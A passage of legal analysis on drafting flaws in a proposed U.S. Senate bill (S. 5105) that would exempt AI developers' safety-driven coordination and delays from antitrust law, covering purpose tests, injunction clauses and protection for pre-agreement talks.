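S. 5105 does include a definition, but it borrows it from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which may lapse. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, Congress has extended that Act only through December 11, 2026. The House-passed defence bill would extend it through 2035, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on November 1 to support the extension.

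If the Act lapsed after Congress passed the AI bill, a court would probably keep using the definition as it stood when the bill passed. The Supreme Court described this way of reading a statute that refers to a specific provision of another in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019). But if the Act lapsed before the bill passed, plaintiffs could argue that the bill had borrowed a definition no longer in force, unless Congress had copied the definition into the bill.

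### Purpose tests that mixed motives fail

The warning signs are words such as "exclusive", "sole" or "only" before "purpose", especially when the company must prove its purpose, because large companies rarely act for just one reason. Clubic reported that Anthropic and OpenAI filed confidentially for stock market listings in the summer of 2026, and that Bergmayer thinks companies sometimes slow down out of caution before a listing. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers, called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel. Customers suing over a delay that began in those months would show the jury the listing plans and the money the companies saved on training.

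The mildest fix is to require that safety be the primary purpose and to add that a financial benefit does not by itself disprove that purpose. Developers would still face discovery into their motives.

Congress could avoid most of that dispute by making the exemption depend on whether conduct was necessary, not on its motive. Lehane's airline precedent works this way. Under the U.S. Code's *Exemption from the antitrust laws*, the Secretary of Transportation can exempt airlines "to the extent necessary" to carry out an approved transaction and anything the approval order "necessarily contemplated". A court has to decide whether the airlines' conduct fits the order, regardless of why they wanted the deal. Under a similar rule, developers would have to wait for an official to approve their delay.

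In emergencies too urgent to wait for approval, a statute could protect a delay if a reasonable developer with the same information would have thought it necessary to reduce a listed risk. Judges should consider only what the developers knew when they decided, because a delay that prevented an attack might look unnecessary a year later if nothing had happened. Expert witnesses would still disagree about the danger, but they would argue about test results instead of executives' private thoughts.

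### An injunction clause that refers back to exempt conduct

Section 4(a) of the Senate bill allows injunctions only against violations, and under section 3(a) exempt conduct is not a violation. Read literally, section 4(a) could not be used against exempt conduct. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make pointless section 4(b), which withdraws the exemption from dangerous conduct. The government would still have to prove a violation as well as the danger.

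Some dangerous conduct involves no such violation. Suppose the three developers in agreement A put all their results on pathogen design into one poorly protected database. A thief could then take everything at once, so the arrangement probably increases the risk that the bill is meant to reduce. But it does not raise prices, cut output or exclude anyone, so the Attorney General could lose even after fully proving the danger.

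Drafters can fix this by describing the conduct without calling it a violation. A clause could let the Attorney General stop any conduct for which a company claims the exemption if it is likely to increase the listed risks, whether or not it breaks the antitrust laws. A similar clause could cover a delay that lasts longer than the risk requires. Drafters can find this error in any bill by checking whether the injunction section relies on a term, such as "violation", that no longer applies to the conduct under the exemption section.

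### Protecting the agreement but not the talks

Developers have to talk before they can agree, and a statute that protects only "agreements" or "contracts" may leave those talks unprotected. Amodei was concerned about this stage. Huamani reported that Amodei wanted the government to mediate "or at least enable" discussions between the laboratories. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company did not need to wait for an exemption before beginning. The subscribers sued six days after the essay.

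S. 5105 partly avoids the error because its delay branch covers coordination as well as signed agreements. But the developers must give notice describing the restriction, and they cannot describe it until they have discussed it. If the talks fail, they will have no restriction to report, so the delay branch may never protect those discussions.

The developers could next try to rely on the sharing branch, but it does not permit them to exchange price or cost information. Three companies that discuss a common limit on computing power could hardly avoid revealing roughly what their training runs cost. If each company later slowed down for its own reasons, customers could cite the failed talks as evidence of a secret agreement.

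According to the U.S. Code, the Shipping Act applies to agreements between shipping lines to "discuss" certain matters as well as to fix them, so the lines can file an agreement that commits them only to talk. An AI statute could let developers file a one-page notice that they intend to discuss a listed risk. Protection would begin the day they filed, whether or not the talks succeeded, and would cover only the subjects in the notice. In an emergency, the developers could file up to two days after the first call.

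Protected talks need limits to prevent collusion. The statute could require an agenda, a lawyer at each meeting and minutes that the developers keep for several years. It should let customers use those minutes to prove price fixing, which an evidence rule like the one for the residency match might prevent. The minutes would also help honest developers prove their reasons for an agreement.
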